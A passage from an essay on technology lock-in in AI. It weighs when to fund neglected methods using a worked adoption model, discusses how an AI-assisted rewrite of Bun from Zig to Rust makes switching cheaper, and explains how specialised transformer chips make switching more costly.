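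In the worked example, with a performance penalty of 1, a sponsor can give A even odds at the start for 25.5. Once B is ten adopters ahead, the same odds cost 61. Suppose that by then everybody will know whether A is worth having. A sponsor who waits pays 61 only if it is, while one who acts now pays 25.5 either way. Acting now is therefore cheaper on average if A has more than about a 42% chance of being worth having.

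So a sponsor doesn't need to be sure before acting, but a method with little chance of success isn't worth supporting this way. The calculation leaves out the possibility that A turns out to be harmful. It also assumes that the sponsor knows how fast B is gaining ground, which few people in machine learning could say with confidence.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer technologies that people can correct later, look for mistakes, keep several options open and avoid commitments that are expensive to reverse. For a funder in AI, that could mean supporting a few research groups on each neglected method, even when none is ready for wide use. The Canadian programme on neural networks did this for one method, and it cost far less than trying to make neural networks the standard in 2004 would have.

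Shared standards can also keep a choice open. If a hospital can test any model with the same patient records and software, it can replace an opaque model without rebuilding everything around it. Apple's secure servers similarly leave the choice of language model open.

### AI that makes switching cheaper

Many of these arguments assume that switching is expensive. AI that writes software may make it cheaper. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to move Bun, a widely used tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner chose Rust partly to make the software safer, because the Rust compiler rejects several kinds of memory error that had caused crashes in Bun.

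The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and says his team would never have done it that way. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Some translated the code or fixed errors, while others checked their work for mistakes.

Sumner writes that until very recently the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Simon Willison (2026) quotes, says more broadly that languages used to lock projects in but increasingly do not, and that Bun could now leave Rust just as easily.

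Sumner is not neutral, because Anthropic owns Bun, employs him and made the model. But in July 2026 Willison checked his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the Rust version in it. This confirms the new version was in use, but not how much time or money it had taken.

Bun was also an unusually good candidate. It had about 60,000 tests written in a language neither version used, so the same tests could check both. Sumner still found 19 new faults after the change, all of which his team has fixed. A company that replaced an opaque model with a readable one would not want identical behaviour, so it would have no such tests for checking whether the job was done. It would also have to pay for the computing to train the new model, even if AI wrote the code.

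Access to the AI can be uncertain too. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that when Gergely met Sumner in San Francisco, the model Sumner had used was temporarily unavailable because of American export controls.

The savings are likely to be largest for software that a neglected technique lacks, such as libraries, conversion tools and code optimized for a particular chip. In the worked example, a technique's popularity would then matter less. Suppose each earlier adopter adds only 0.05 to a technique's value, because AI can quickly build missing tools. If A has a performance disadvantage of 1, its chance from an even start is still 25%. But a sponsor now has to give A a lead of 20 adopters for even odds, twice as many as before.

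Latecomers benefit from the same change. Once B is ten adopters ahead, A still has a 12.5% chance if each adopter adds 0.05, compared with none if each adds 0.1. Easier switching therefore helps a neglected method recover, but makes it harder for a sponsor to keep that method in the lead. The performance penalty matters as much as before, so research to reduce it becomes more valuable relative to funding a head start.

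### Chips that make switching more expensive

Spending on hardware could have the opposite effect. Most AI chips can run any model that consists largely of matrix multiplication, so buying more of them does not commit a company to transformers. But some newer chips are much more specialised. In 2024 the American start-up Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers. In February 2026 Taalas, a Canadian company, presented one with the weights of a small language model built into the circuits.

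These chips are fast because their designers gave up flexibility. Suppose a company paid $10 billion for chips that run only transformers, and the chips have half their useful life left. If the company switched to another kind of model, it would have to write off about $5 billion. That is roughly 30,000 times what Sumner's translation would have cost, so cheaper programming would have little effect on whether the company switched.

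Specialised chips are still a small part of the market, and many only run finished models, so researchers could keep developing alternatives on ordinary GPUs. But a company is unlikely to adopt an alternative that its own machines cannot run, even if it performs well in the laboratory.

Privacy-preserving training and tools for inspecting models can run on existing GPUs, so they should become easier to adopt as AI does more of the programming. Transformers whose weights are mostly zero and computation on encrypted data would benefit less, because today's chips run both inefficiently.

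Designers can also include protection in a chip before most buyers ask for it. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, Nvidia announced the H100 with security features for processing private data. Cloud companies could later turn those features on without replacing the chips.

Support for anything that depends on hardware must come early. Hooker puts the development time for a new chip at two to three years, and large companies typically expect to use their servers for five or six. If designers leave a feature out of a chip they begin in late 2026, machines without it could still be running in 2033. Someone who wants a software library for private training loses much less by waiting a year, because AI will probably make the library cheaper to write.
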